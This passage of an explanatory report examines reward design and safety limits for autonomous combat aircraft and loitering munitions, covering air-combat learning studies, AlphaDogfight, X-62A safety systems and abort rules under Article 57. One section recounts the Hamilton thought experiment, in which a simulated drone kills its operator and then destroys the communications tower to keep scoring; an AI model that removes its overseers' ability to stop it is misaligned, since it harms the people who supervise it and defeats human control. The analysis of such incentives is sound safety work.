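The Swiss study comes closest to a real test. Its standard reward function penalized an agent for shooting down a teammate but did not penalize the teammate for being hit. When Selmonaj and colleagues also took 2 points from the victim, friendly fire and kills both became rarer and more fights ended in a draw, which is the caution that a larger penalty for losses should produce. The researchers concluded that accepting some risk of friendly fire improved combat performance and kept the original version.

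They also tested additions to the reward of agents trained only to escape. These agents survived longest with penalties alone. Adding 0.1 points for each step spent more than 13 km from an opponent, and subtracting 0.1 for each step closer than 6 km, made them slightly worse. The researchers' explanation is that an agent could collect enough bonuses to keep a positive total even after being shot down. Twenty steps beyond 13 km would be enough. This can't be the whole explanation, because an aircraft that is shot down also loses its later bonuses. When the bonus also depended on speed, agents flew out of the area more often.

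An older experiment shows that judging a reward term by its purpose can be misleading. In *Homotopy Based Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy for Autonomous Air Combat* (2021), Zhu, Zheng and colleagues trained a drone to reach a firing position 200 to 3,000 metres from an aircraft in level flight. Coming closer than 200 metres did not count as a win, so ramming earned nothing here either. The basic reward function covered only winning, losing and the time taken. They then added shaping terms for good angles and a good distance, expecting these to speed up learning.

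| Starting position | Win rate without shaping | Win rate with permanent shaping | Win rate with shaping that fades out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Head-on | 73% | 7% | 99.9% |
| Neutral | 100% | 4% | 100% |
| Opponent behind | 7% | 0% | 98% |

Zhu and colleagues attribute the failures to shaping terms that pulled the agent away from its real task. Their formula may explain how, because it penalizes distance only within 3,000 metres, and the penalty there never falls below a fixed minimum. A drone therefore loses more points per step once it enters firing range. From the neutral start, runs with permanent shaping lasted 23 seconds on average, compared with 40 without it, so the agent was mostly failing quickly. It may have learned to end its runs early, like the search drones that fled their grid, but the paper does not break down how the runs ended.

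### When a hit is partly luck

Most of these reward functions give points for results, such as a hit or a kill. *Calculated Moves* (Toubman, 2020), a doctoral thesis on computer-controlled opponents for training fighter pilots, examined a problem with this. Its simplest reward function gave 1 for winning a fight and 0 for anything else, so an aircraft that survived without winning scored the same as one that went down.

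Toubman called such rewards unstable, because the same action in the same situation can succeed once and fail the next time. Suppose a missile fired from a good position hits 60% of the time. The first three such shots will all miss in 6.4% of cases, and an agent that learns from those results will rate a good tactic too low. Another agent may fire from a bad position, hit by luck and learn to do it again.

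Toubman's agents chose from a list of rules, each with a weight that determined how likely the agent was to use it. A win added 50 to the weights of the rules that had contributed, but a defeat subtracted only 25. Based on early trials, Toubman capped the punishment so that an occasional failure would not eliminate a rule that usually worked. If an agent wins 40% of its fights with a rule, the rule's weight rises by an average of 5 points per fight with the cap, but would fall by 10 if wins and defeats both changed it by 50. The cap also means that a rule gains weight on average whenever the agent wins more than a third of its fights with it, even if the agent usually loses.

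A more direct remedy is to reward each shot according to its chance of hitting. If a shot has a 60% chance of hitting and a hit is worth 100 points, the agent gets 60 points whether or not it hits. This removes luck from the reward but depends on a good estimate of the odds. If the estimate is too high at long range, the agent will learn to fire from there.

Luck can also favour ramming, because a ram usually hits more reliably than a missile. In the release-or-ram model with a continuation value of 50, releasing is worth 100 points on average and ramming 90. But if hitting and surviving are independent, an agent that tries each once has a 36% chance of scoring higher by ramming. Modern training averages over many thousands of runs, so luck is more likely to slow learning than to reverse its result. It remains a serious problem when there are few runs, as there would be with real aircraft.

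### The drone that attacked its operator

Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told the best-known story about a military drone and its reward function at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London in May 2023. The story did not come from an experiment. In it, a simulated drone earned points for destroying anti-aircraft missile sites, but a human operator had the final say on each strike. When the operator refused permission, the drone missed out on points, so it killed the operator. After it was trained to lose points for killing the operator, it destroyed the communications tower that the operator used to stop it.

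The story spread around the world within days. Hamilton then told the society that he had misspoken, and that the scenario was a "thought experiment" from outside the military that the Air Force had never run. He added that nobody would need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. The Air Force also denied that any such simulation had taken place.

The story is therefore not evidence of what any drone has done, but its logic can still be checked with invented numbers. Suppose ten missile sites are worth 100 points each, and the operator forbids three of the strikes. An obedient drone scores 700. A drone that first kills the operator scores 1,000 if it may fire whenever nobody tells it not to, but zero if it needs explicit approval for every strike. It gains from killing the operator only under the first rule, and a designer can choose the second.

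A penalty of 400 points for killing the operator would lower that plan's score to 600, below the score for obedience. Destroying the tower would still earn 1,000, so the designer would need another penalty for that, and then one for every other way of silencing the operator. Awarding points only for strikes that the operator has approved works better here, because the drone then gains nothing by attacking the operator or the tower. It could still gain by getting approvals that the operator did not mean to give, for example by making a harmless site look like a threat.

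The thought experiment cannot show how likely a trained agent would be to behave like this. To learn the behaviour, the agent would need a simulation that included the operator and the tower as things the drone can destroy, and it would have to attack them often enough during training to discover that doing so increased its reward. None of the five simulations above includes a human who can forbid a strike, so none of them could have produced the behaviour or ruled it out.

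## The AlphaDogfight Trials and the move to real aircraft

In August 2020, software from a 30-person company called Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. It won mainly by flying straight at its opponent and firing. The match concluded the AlphaDogfight Trials, which DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, organized to find out whether software could learn close-range air combat. A little over two years later, DARPA and the Air Force began letting such software fly a real jet, under safety rules that the contest had lacked.

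### The contest and its scoring

DARPA picked eight teams, including small companies, a university research institute and Lockheed Martin. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL) built the simulator and ran the event, as DeMay, White and colleagues (2022) describe in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. Each fight matched two simulated F-16s. The software knew the exact position, speed and orientation of both aircraft, which DeMay and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic.

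The only weapon was the gun. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains the scoring from the point of view of Lockheed's team, which came second. An aircraft did damage only while its opponent was between 500 and 3,000 feet away and inside a 2-degree cone ahead of its nose. The damage per second was (3,000 − d)/2,500, where d is the distance in feet, so it rose from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500. An aircraft lost when its health ran out or it flew below 1,000 feet, and a fight that lasted 300 seconds was a draw.

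Heron beat Aurora Flight Sciences 17–2 in the semi-final and Lockheed 16–4 in the final. Over the whole event, its agent shot down 213 computer opponents and lost 16 times, according to the Center for Public Integrity. The human pilot, whose call sign was Banger, had watched the earlier fights and tried to evade the head-on attacks. He lasted longest in the fifth fight but never fired a shot.

Heron's agent turned towards its opponent at the start of each fight, fired as the two aircraft closed and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Human pilots in training normally have to stay at least 500 feet apart and may not attack head-on. One reason is the risk of collision. F-16s and F/A-18s have had dozens of collisions in recent decades, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. Another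 reason is that a pilot who destroys an enemy at very close range may fly into the debris.

Even without a ban on head-on attacks, the 500-foot separation rule would have prevented most of Heron's opening shots. As a rough calculation, suppose two aircraft approach each other at a combined 1,200 mph, and one turns away at 9 g while the other flies straight on. Moving 500 feet sideways takes about 1.9 seconds, and the gap shrinks by about 3,300 feet in that time. A pilot following the rule therefore has to turn away before the opponent is in gun range. A pilot who will accept a 100-foot miss can keep firing until the aircraft are about 1,500 feet apart.

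### Accepting the risk of a collision without seeking one

Heron's tactic was risky but not kamikaze. The agent lost only 7% of its decided fights against other software, and it turned away before impact. Ramming would have gained it nothing, because an aircraft did no damage from closer than 500 feet.

The scoring doesn't seem to have discouraged collisions either. Pope and colleagues list gunfire and the altitude limit as the ways to lose, but do not mention collisions. If the simulator ignored them, two aircraft could have flown through each other without harm, and the agent probably turned away only to escape the opponent's gun or line up its next shot. The fight ended as soon as either aircraft's health reached zero, so debris could not matter and the winner's survival beyond that point had no value.

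The Center for Public Integrity attributed the tactic to the software's lack of a self-preservation instinct, but the agent did have an incentive to avoid being shot, because that lost it the fight. It was reckless only about dangers that the scoring appears to have left out. Heron could have tested whether the scoring was the cause by retraining the agent with any pass within 500 feet counted as a loss for both aircraft.

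Heron's own reward function was simple. The company's vice president, Brett Darcey, said in Overt Defense's *Exclusive Interview* (2020) that it was based on the angle between the aircraft's nose and the target, the distance to the target and "some other things built off of that". He did not mention collisions. The team trained many agents against each other in a league and kept the ones that won most often. As the agents improved at conventional manoeuvring, more of their fights ended in draws, because none could hold another in its sights. Agents that fired head-on at the start of a fight, a tactic nobody at Heron had programmed, could still win, and they rose to the top of the league.

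Lockheed's agent switched between three policies. One tried to get behind the opponent, and its reward included a penalty for coming within about 800 feet of it from behind, which Lockheed added to prevent overshooting. The other two, the "shooters", had no penalty for coming too close. Their reward also did not depend on the direction of attack, so they learned to attack from every side, including head-on.

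Lockheed's reward function discouraged the closest head-on passes. The reward for aiming at the opponent faded out below about 1,000 feet, but the penalty for being in the opponent's sights continued down to about 400 feet. At 700 feet, with the aircraft pointing at each other, the agent therefore lost points and gained almost none, although under the contest's scoring both aircraft were doing equal damage. Training with this reward would encourage an agent to break off early, which may have helped Heron win the final, though Pope and colleagues did not test this.

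DeMay and colleagues warn that reward shaping is "prone to incentivizing behaviors that are often unintended". They suggest training an agent on increasingly difficult tasks, which can make shaping unnecessary. This advice fits Lockheed's shooters better than Heron's agent. The shooters attacked head-on because of how Lockheed had shaped their reward. Heron's agent did so because head-on attacks won fights, so an agent rewarded only for winning would have had the same incentive. DARPA would have had to change the contest's rules to remove that incentive.

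### Safety rules for a real jet

The contest was the first step in DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme, which then moved on to the X-62A. This was a two-seat F-16 that the Air Force had modified for testing flight-control software. Learned agents first flew it in December 2022. DARPA (2023) reported that the early flights showed some differences from the simulations but no major problems. Kohler (2024) reported in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

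In September 2023, the X-62A fought mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. The X-62A began with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to attacks and finally flew nose-to-nose passes, in which the two jets came within 2,000 feet of each other. That is twenty times the distance of Heron's closest passes, so the flights did not repeat Heron's tactic.

The team put safety rules into the agents' training, into separate software on the aircraft and into the hands of the pilots on board.

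In training, the agents had to learn to avoid collisions and stay within the aircraft's limits. They also had to follow combat training rules, such as firing only with a clear line of fire, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). The earlier simulations had no rules against overstressing the airframe, and the team added them before the live dogfights.

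In *Autonomy for the World*, Shield AI, one of the companies that supplied agents, says its criteria for breaking off an engagement included a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet and a separation of at least 1,000 feet, twice the usual distance for human pilots. The agents also had to score kills in more than 90% of fights that they began with the advantage and lose fewer than 10% of those they began on the defensive. Before flying, they had to pass tests in simulation and then on real aircraft hardware.

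On early flights, pilots found that Shield AI's agent closed in too aggressively when attacking with the gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that tied the agent's closing speed to its distance from the target. Engineers built the rule into the training, and the company reports that precision and safety improved immediately. Shield AI calls the rule a constraint but does not say whether it was a hard limit or only a penalty in the reward.

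The X-62A has separate safety software that does not depend on what the agent has learned. This system of "safety trips" dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits, according to The Air Current. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental software, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. The engineers left this system unchanged for the AI flights. Bill Gray, the Air Force Test Pilot School's chief test pilot, described the agents as "completely unproven robots", but the school rated every flight as low risk, meaning no riskier than flying an F-16 normally.

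The safety trips also sped up the work. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the team could revise an agent and fly it again within hours. Johns Hopkins APL supplied another layer, a program that connected each agent to the aircraft. APL built training rules and safety protocols into the software and monitored them.

The safety pilots could also disconnect the AI themselves, but never had to during the dogfights. Colonel James Valpiani, who then headed the Test Pilot School, told The Debrief that the agents had not broken any training rules during the campaign.

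This is good evidence that learned software can fly close to another aircraft without breaking the rules. It is weaker evidence that the agents' training was enough by itself, because a safety trip disconnects the agent automatically and none of these accounts gives the number of trips. That number would let outsiders judge how often the agents came close to a limit.

It is also unclear to anyone outside the programme how many fights the AI lost because of the separation rule. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reported that officials refused to release the win–loss record, citing national security. The human opponent was also following safety rules, which a real enemy would not have to do. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists uncooperative adversaries, contested environments and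 real sensors among the things missing from the X-62A's flights.

The Air Force has since added some of what was missing. In autumn 2025, it flew a real jet against simulated missiles, using agents that Lockheed and the Test Pilot School had trained to evade them. The crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded its safety limits. One agent banked right and pushed the nose down in order to go left, which left the crew floating in their seats, a flight test engineer told Aerospace America. The manoeuvre surprised the crew even though the agent was pursuing the objective it had been trained on, survival.

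In April 2026, an agent on the X-62A used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft. The school also tested stricter safety rules that keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

### Correcting a command before it breaks a limit

A safety trip ends the test run because it takes all control away from the agent. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a gentler method on the X-62A. The software, Guardrails, sits between the pilot or AI and the flight controls and changes a command only as much as safety requires.

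Guardrails needs a mathematical model of the aircraft, a limit to enforce and a backup manoeuvre, such as returning to level flight. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began the backup manoeuvre now. The aircraft is in a safe state if, in this prediction, it stays within the limit throughout and ends in a condition that the backup manoeuvre can maintain.

If the limit is a floor of 10,000 feet and pulling out of a particular dive takes 3,000 feet, the aircraft has to start pulling out by 13,000 feet. A system that checked only the current altitude would detect no violation at 12,000 feet, when it would already be too late to stay above the floor.

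As the aircraft nears the edge of the safe region, Guardrails mixes the pilot's command with the backup manoeuvre. A number called λ sets the mixture, from 0, where the pilot's command passes through unchanged, to 1, where the backup manoeuvre replaces it.

In fourteen test scenarios over five flights, a human pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and location, and guardrails kept the aircraft within them every time. The guardrails make each limit a hard constraint, but their protection depends on the quality of the model and the choice of limits. For example, a system with an altitude floor but no separation rule would let an aircraft ram another.

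Keeping away from another aircraft is harder than staying above a floor, because the other aircraft moves. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) tested a related safety filter in simulation. A learned controller flew a model of the X-62A towards another aircraft, and the filter had to make it turn away in time. In combat, an enemy could swerve unexpectedly, which would be a problem for such a filter as it is for projection. If the filter allows for the worst case, it will keep the aircraft too far away to fight well.

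### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

The Air Force plans to use this kind of autonomy in its Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), uncrewed jets that will fly alongside crewed fighters. On 16 June 2026, it chose General Atomics to produce the FQ-42 and Anduril to produce the FQ-44, and it eventually wants 1,000 CCAs (Seck, 2026, *Air Force Puts Afterburners on Drone Wingman Development*). As of September, it planned to have at least 500 by 2032 (Trevithick, 2026, *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032 Now In USAF's Plans*).

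Officials say they expect to put these aircraft at risk. An Air Force announcement published by DVIDS, the military's media service, calls them "affordable, risk-tolerant aircraft". Wargames suggested that large numbers of cheaper CCAs would be more valuable in a Pacific war than a few advanced ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Revisiting Production Goals for CCA with Eye Toward 'Scale'*. In 2020, Peter Singer, a think-tank analyst and author, suggested that AI aircraft could serve as "sacrificial lambs" that draw enemy fire away from human pilots.

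None of these statements includes an acceptable loss rate, an objective function or a setting for how much risk the software may take. The Air Force may have decided all three in private, since it kept even the results of the 2023 dogfights secret. "Risk-tolerant" could mean that commanders will send the aircraft into dangerous airspace, that the software will accept a poor chance of survival once there, or both. Commanders can change where they send the aircraft from one mission to the next, but the chance of survival the software will accept depends on how the developers set it up.

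Price alone would not stop a CCA from ramming. Estimates range from $5 million to $30 million per aircraft. With the invented odds from the release-or-ram model, ramming is worthwhile against a target worth more than about 2.7 times the drone, or about $13 million for the cheapest CCA and $80 million for the most expensive. An F-35 costs roughly $90 million, so an enemy fighter of similar value would justify ramming even with a $30 million drone.

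Requiring human approval for weapon release might not prevent ramming, because an aircraft that rams releases no weapon. The Air Force stressed that it had kept human oversight of weapon release when a prototype of Anduril's aircraft fired an AIM-120 missile at a digital target, according to the Air Force Life Cycle Management Center's *Air Force conducts live-fire test for Collaborative Combat Aircraft program*. A minimum distance from other aircraft, like the X-62A's 1,000 feet, would directly rule out ramming.

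A CCA also has no safety pilot. The X-62A's safety trips hand control to a person on board, and the Air Force's newer test aircraft still carry a pilot. In summer 2026, an AI agent began flying a modified front-line F-16 from the VENOM programme, in which the pilot can switch between human and AI control, according to DARPA (2026). On an uncrewed jet, the software that takes over when a safety limit is reached has to fly the aircraft to safety by itself.

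A pilot in a nearby fighter could supervise a CCA, but may have little attention to spare. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, said in December 2026 that the mental load on operators was already "literally overwhelming" (Trevithick 2026, *Pilots 'Risk Drowning In Data' When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had argued in 2023 that a person who tries to intervene in a machine-speed dogfight will lose. If they are right, a supervising pilot will rarely be able to stop a CCA from taking a bad risk in the last seconds of an attack, so its limits will have to be in the software before takeoff.

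## Loitering munitions that can abort or come home

The Air Force expects to get most of its CCAs back. A loitering munition destroys itself when it attacks, but its operator can often call off the strike before then. Calling it off protects people near the target, but the weapon survives only if it is designed to land. Otherwise, it may have to strike another target or self-destruct.

### Who can call off the attack, and until when

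The Switchblade 300, made by the American company AeroVironment, weighs about 2.5 kg with its launch tube and fits in a soldier's backpack. The operator guides it using video from its cameras. William Nichols, who ran the US Army's programme for such weapons, said in C4ISRNET's *First, don't call them "kamikaze drones"* (2015) that the operator can make the weapon climb out of its dive by pulling back on the joystick at least four seconds before detonation. The operator can then choose another target or set off the warhead in the air. A Switchblade at its top speed of 100 mph covers about 180 metres in those last four seconds, and the operator can no longer pull it out of the dive if someone steps into view during that time.

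Soldiers cannot recover a Switchblade after launch, C4ISRNET reported. The Army's January 2022 requirements for this type of weapon, reproduced in GlobalSecurity.org's *Switchblade*, also use the four-second mark and call for the warhead to disarm itself after an abort. They list landing and reusing an unfired weapon only as an "objective", a goal beyond the minimum. In a 2021 test, a larger drone launched a Switchblade 300 and the testers recovered both aircraft, according to Seapower (2021). The airframe can evidently survive recovery, but soldiers in the field would have to land it near their own position with a live warhead.

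AeroVironment made a broader claim for the larger Switchblade 600, saying that operators can abort "at any time" (ASDNews, *AeroVironment Introduces Family of Loitering Missile Systems*, 2020). That cannot be literally true, because a weapon diving at 115 mph needs some distance to pull out.

Delilah is a jet-powered Israeli cruise missile that weighs 187 kg and flies up to 250 km. It can circle an area while a weapons officer, usually in the fighter that launched it, watches its video and picks a target. Most cruise missiles instead head for a target that the crew programmed before launch. Delilah's officer can also call off the attack, but it is unclear how late in the dive this is possible. Delilah appears unable to land, so the missile is lost even if the officer finds no target.

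Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), can search for much longer. IAI's *HAROP* (2025) advertises nine hours of endurance, human supervision from a remote station and the ability to abort. The operator can abort until "seconds" before impact, according to an IAI source quoted in Vayu Aerospace's *IAI's family of loitering attack systems*. The operator can then attack again with the same Harop, according to IAI material that Bode and Watts (2023) cite in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*. IAI's brochure does not mention landing, and ArmsNet, an anonymous database, lists Harop as "non-recoverable". An unused Harop is therefore probably wrecked at the end of its flight, though this evidence is weak.

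Harop's predecessor, Harpy, homes in on radar signals and can attack without an operator's approval. If the radar shuts down, Harpy can break off its dive and resume circling, as Bode and Watts describe. This protects a radar crew that switches off in time, but it would not protect passengers on a bus stopped beside a working radar, because Harpy's seeker detects only the signal.

Anduril's Roadrunner-M is a reusable, jet-powered interceptor that takes off vertically and carries an explosive warhead for use against drones and other aircraft. An operator marks a target as hostile and orders the attack. If the target turns out to be harmless, the operator can recall the Roadrunner, which lands upright on four fold-out legs and can fly again after refuelling, according to The War Zone's *Roadrunner Reusable Anti-Air Interceptor Breaks Cover*. Anduril's founder, Palmer Luckey, told Defense Daily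 that some Roadrunners had flown dozens of times. Anduril has not said publicly how late in an attack an operator can recall one.

| Weapon | Who can abort | Latest moment | If it finds no target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 300 | Operator | About four seconds before detonation | Lost in normal use |
| Delilah | Weapons officer, usually in the launching aircraft | Unclear | Apparently lost |
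| Harop | Operator at a control station | "Seconds" before impact | Probably lost |
| Roadrunner-M | Operator | Unclear | Lands and flies again |

Operators can launch an interceptor earlier if they can recover it. Chris Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, told The War Zone that they can "launch without regret", before they know whether a radar contact is a threat. Suppose an expendable interceptor costs $100,000 and a recoverable one $300,000. If more than two thirds of launches are false alarms and every recalled interceptor lands safely, the recoverable one is cheaper to use, leaving aside fuel and maintenance. Roadrunner may cost more than $300,000. Trimble reports in *Anduril To Produce Roadrunner-M Interceptors For Defense Department* that the Pentagon ordered more than 500 for nearly $250 million, or just under $500,000 each if the price covers nothing else.

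### Strike now or keep searching

Any weapon that searches for targets may pass up a good one to look for a better one. In 1998, the US Air Force and Army began work with Lockheed Martin on a munition whose software would have made this choice. The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) was a 45 kg jet-powered weapon with a laser radar. Its software would have measured the shapes of objects on the ground, compared them with stored shapes of military vehicles and selected the target with the highest priority.

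LOCAAS could search for up to 30 minutes at about 200 knots, long enough to fly 100 nautical miles. To cover its planned search area of 25 square nautical miles, its sensor would have had to scan a strip about 460 metres wide. The developers expected each one to cost $30,000 if they built 12,000. The programme cost about $150 million before it was cancelled.

A simple model shows how selective such a munition should be. Suppose it sees one candidate target per look, cannot return to an earlier one, and can strike only once. Each candidate's value is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The munition should strike if the candidate is worth more than the expected value of continuing to search.

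On the last look, the munition gains nothing by searching further, so any target with a positive value is worth striking. With one look left after the current one, the next candidate has an expected value of 0.5, so the munition should pass up anything worth less. With two looks left, the next candidate has an even chance of being worth more than 0.5, and candidates above 0.5 are worth 0.75 on average. If the next candidate is worth less, the munition goes on to the last look, where the expected value is 0.5. The new threshold is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625. In general, if the threshold is a with some number of looks left, it is (1 + a²)/2 with one more.

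A munition that can land still has value after its last look. The right-hand column sets this continuation value at 0.6.

| Looks left after this one | Lowest value worth striking, no recovery | Lowest value worth striking, recovery worth 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.695 | 0.767 |
| 2 | 0.625 | 0.731 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 |

Both munitions accept less valuable targets as fuel runs out, but the recoverable one never strikes anything worth less than 0.6. With four looks per flight, the expendable munition reaches its last look in 22% of flights and then strikes whatever it finds, while the recoverable one returns unused in 23%.

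Recovery raises the average value of a four-look flight from 0.742 to 0.794. But a munition that has to fly home must save fuel for the trip, which leaves less time to search. If the return trip uses up one look, the average is 0.767, still better than the expendable munition's. If it uses up two, the average drops to 0.731 and the expendable munition does slightly better.

The value of recovering a munition depends on its price and its target. Bode and Watts report that a Switchblade 300 probably costs about $50,000. If a target worth 1 in the model is a $5 million air-defence vehicle, price alone would give recovery a value of only 0.01, and the option to land would hardly affect which targets are worth striking. Recovery matters much more for an expensive interceptor sent against cheap drones or unidentified contacts. It is worth less if the trip home is dangerous. If only 80% of returning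 munitions arrive, a recovery value of 0.6 falls to 0.48.

Distance also affects how selective the weapon can be. AeroVironment's Switchblade 400 can loiter for about 27 minutes over a target area 20 km away but only 15 minutes at 35 km, according to Overt Defense's *AUSA 2025* (2025). If each look took five minutes, it would have five looks at the shorter distance and three at the longer one. In the expendable version of the model, the first threshold would fall from 0.742 to 0.625, so an operator farther from the target area should accept worse targets.

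Enemy fire lowers the thresholds too. If it has a one-in-ten chance of destroying the munition before each new look, the threshold with three looks left falls from 0.695 to 0.58. Targets that stay put raise the thresholds, because the munition can look at all of them first and go back to the best. With four looks and no enemy fire, the best target would be worth 0.8 on average. This is seldom possible with mobile launchers or radars that switch off.

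The model assumes that the software identifies objects correctly. A munition with only one warhead loses its chance at the real target if it attacks a false one. Suppose it inspects ten objects in random order, only one of which is a real target. Its software accepts the real target 90% of the time and each false one 5% of the time. If the munition strikes the first object that the software accepts, it hits the real target in 72% of flights, a false one in 21% and nothing in 6%.

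A stricter setting might accept the real target only 80% of the time and each false one 1% of the time. The munition then hits the real target in 76% of flights and a false one in 5%. It rejects more of the real targets it inspects, but hits real targets more often overall because it strikes fewer false ones first. In 18% of flights it finds nothing to strike. An expendable munition is lost on those flights, while a recoverable one can land and try again, so strict identification loses fewer munitions when they are recoverable.

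None of these thresholds protects civilians. The model would still favour striking a valuable target parked beside a school. A penalty for civilian harm would not reliably prevent this, so the software or the operator has to rule out unlawful targets before applying the threshold, even on the last look.

### The duty to cancel an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, also requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack, even after it has begun, if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection. They must do the same if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.

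The United States and Israel, where all of these weapons come from, have not joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Its version of the rule requires each side to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

Article 57 does not explicitly require a weapon to have an abort function, and lawyers disagree about whether the duty implies one. On a narrow reading, the duty applies only to people who can still stop the attack. Armies have long fired shells and rockets that nobody can call back, and few lawyers would call every such weapon unlawful. On this reading, the attacker meets the duty by checking the target carefully before firing and cancelling any shots not yet fired.

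On a broader reading of Article 57's duty to cancel an attack, a weapon that searches for hours needs some way to stop it. Otherwise, an armed force could avoid the duty by building weapons that send nothing back, because the facts that require cancellation can become apparent only if someone is looking. Article 57 also requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their means of attack, so a commander may have to choose a munition with an abort function over an otherwise similar one without it.

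The narrow reading works well for a shell that lands within a minute, because little is likely to change on the way. It is much less convincing for a weapon that circles for nine hours, during which a convoy can leave and a market can open. The law doesn't seem to require an abort function on every munition, but without one the attacker needs another reason to believe that the target will still be lawful when the weapon strikes. The attacker might have one if the search is short and over open sea, but probably not if it is long and over a town.

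Lawyers can also disagree about when the attack begins. If it begins at launch, the duty to cancel lasts for the whole search. If it begins with the dive, the attacker has only seconds to cancel, but must verify the target just before the dive instead of hours earlier. Under both views, the attacker should check the target at the end of the search, when the information is most recent.

An abort function also depends on the radio link. IAI advertises Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, but that does not guarantee that an abort command will get through. If the link fails during a dive, the software might continue the attack, resume circling or destroy the weapon in the air. Programming it to continue makes the weapon harder to defeat by jamming, but it also means that enemy jamming can prevent the operator from aborting to spare civilians.

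### Is Switchblade a missile or a drone?

American officials have called Switchblade both a missile and a drone. Nichols told C4ISRNET that "drone" was "a complete misnomer", because Army regulations class it as a missile. He compared it to the TOW, an anti-tank missile that an operator also guides in flight. But the U.S. Department of Defense's *Flick of a Switch*, an article celebrating Switchblade's development, calls it a "portable UAV", or unmanned aerial vehicle. When the White House announced a shipment to Ukraine in March 2022, it listed "Tactical Unmanned Aerial Systems".

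Both names fit the weapon's history. According to *Switchblade*, AeroVironment's own history (Moncourtois and Hush, 2020), it began in 2004 as a small unarmed aircraft that the Army wanted to fire from a gun to inspect battle damage. The company later armed it and now also calls it a loitering missile. Delilah had a similar past, since its name first belonged to an anti-radar drone based on an American target aircraft.

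Heather Penney, in *Stop calling Switchblades 'drones'* (2022), argues that the designers' intention should decide whether a weapon is a munition or a UAV. In her view, munitions achieve their effect "through self-destruction", while UAVs are meant for repeated use, so a loitering munition is still a munition even if its operator can recover it when it finds no target. She warns that loose language leads to bad policy, such as export rules that treat large reusable drones like missiles and make it hard for the United States to supply its allies.

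Penney is a fellow at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies and spent about a decade at defence companies, including Northrop Grumman and Lockheed Martin but not AeroVironment. Northrop supplies the Switchblade's warhead and makes the Global Hawk, a large reusable drone of the kind whose export she wants to ease. Her former employers would benefit if governments accepted her argument, though that doesn't make it wrong.

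Penney's test works well for the Switchblade 300, which soldiers launch at a target and do not expect to recover. It works less well for Roadrunner-M, which Anduril designed to fly many times but to destroy itself in an attack. Luckey described Roadrunner as "somewhere between a reusable missile" and a full-scale autonomous aircraft. Penney could still classify it as a munition because every successful attack destroys it, but it would then count as a munition however many times it had flown home, and repeated use would no longer distinguish a UAV from a munition, as her test supposes.

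According to Bode and Watts, the operator of an ordinary guided missile usually knows at launch roughly where and when it will strike, but the operator of a loitering munition may know only what kind of target it will attack and the area it will search. Calling both weapons missiles obscures this difference. A larger search area and a longer search make the outcome harder to predict, so Bode and Watts want legal limits on the area and duration of the search. They also have a position to defend, because they published their report with Article 36, a group that campaigns for rules on autonomous weapons.

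Nichols's description weakens this objection for the early Switchblade. He told C4ISRNET that soldiers did not fly it around an area looking for targets, but used its cameras to help hit a target they already knew about. By contrast, AeroVironment's *Switchblade® 600* advertises more than 40 minutes of loitering, "persistent presence over target areas" and less need for other reconnaissance. Because the company markets this model as a way to search, it cannot easily dismiss questions about searching by calling the weapon a missile.

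Waiting can also protect civilians. Nichols says Switchblade operators in Afghanistan called off attacks more than a dozen times when mortars or other weapons without an operator in control could have killed civilians. Nichols, who ran the programme, gave no details, so outsiders cannot check the figure. He also compares Switchblade with mortars rather than with holding fire. Still, the mechanism is plausible, because a mortar crew cannot stop a round in the air.

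That benefit depends on a person watching the video and being able to abort. Most of the 24 loitering munitions that Bode and Watts catalogued have an abort function, according to their makers or other public sources. Bode and Watts caution that such sources cannot establish how soldiers use these weapons in combat. An operator who supervises several munitions, or loses the video to jamming, may be able to abort but not see a reason to until it is too late.

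An abort function does not by itself make a weapon an aircraft. In *Request for Information for Mobile-Long Range Precision Strike Missile (M-LRPSM)*, the US government asked companies for a missile with a range of at least 25 km that could change course, switch targets and abort. Drones have also begun to carry loitering munitions much as they carry missiles. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and AeroVironment Complete First-Ever Air Launch of Switchblade 600* (2025) describes a reusable MQ-9A launching two Switchblade 600s over a test range in Arizona in July 2025. The Switchblades served as the MQ-9A's munitions, but launching them from the air also extended the area they could search.

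## Long-range attack drones and the case for calling them missiles

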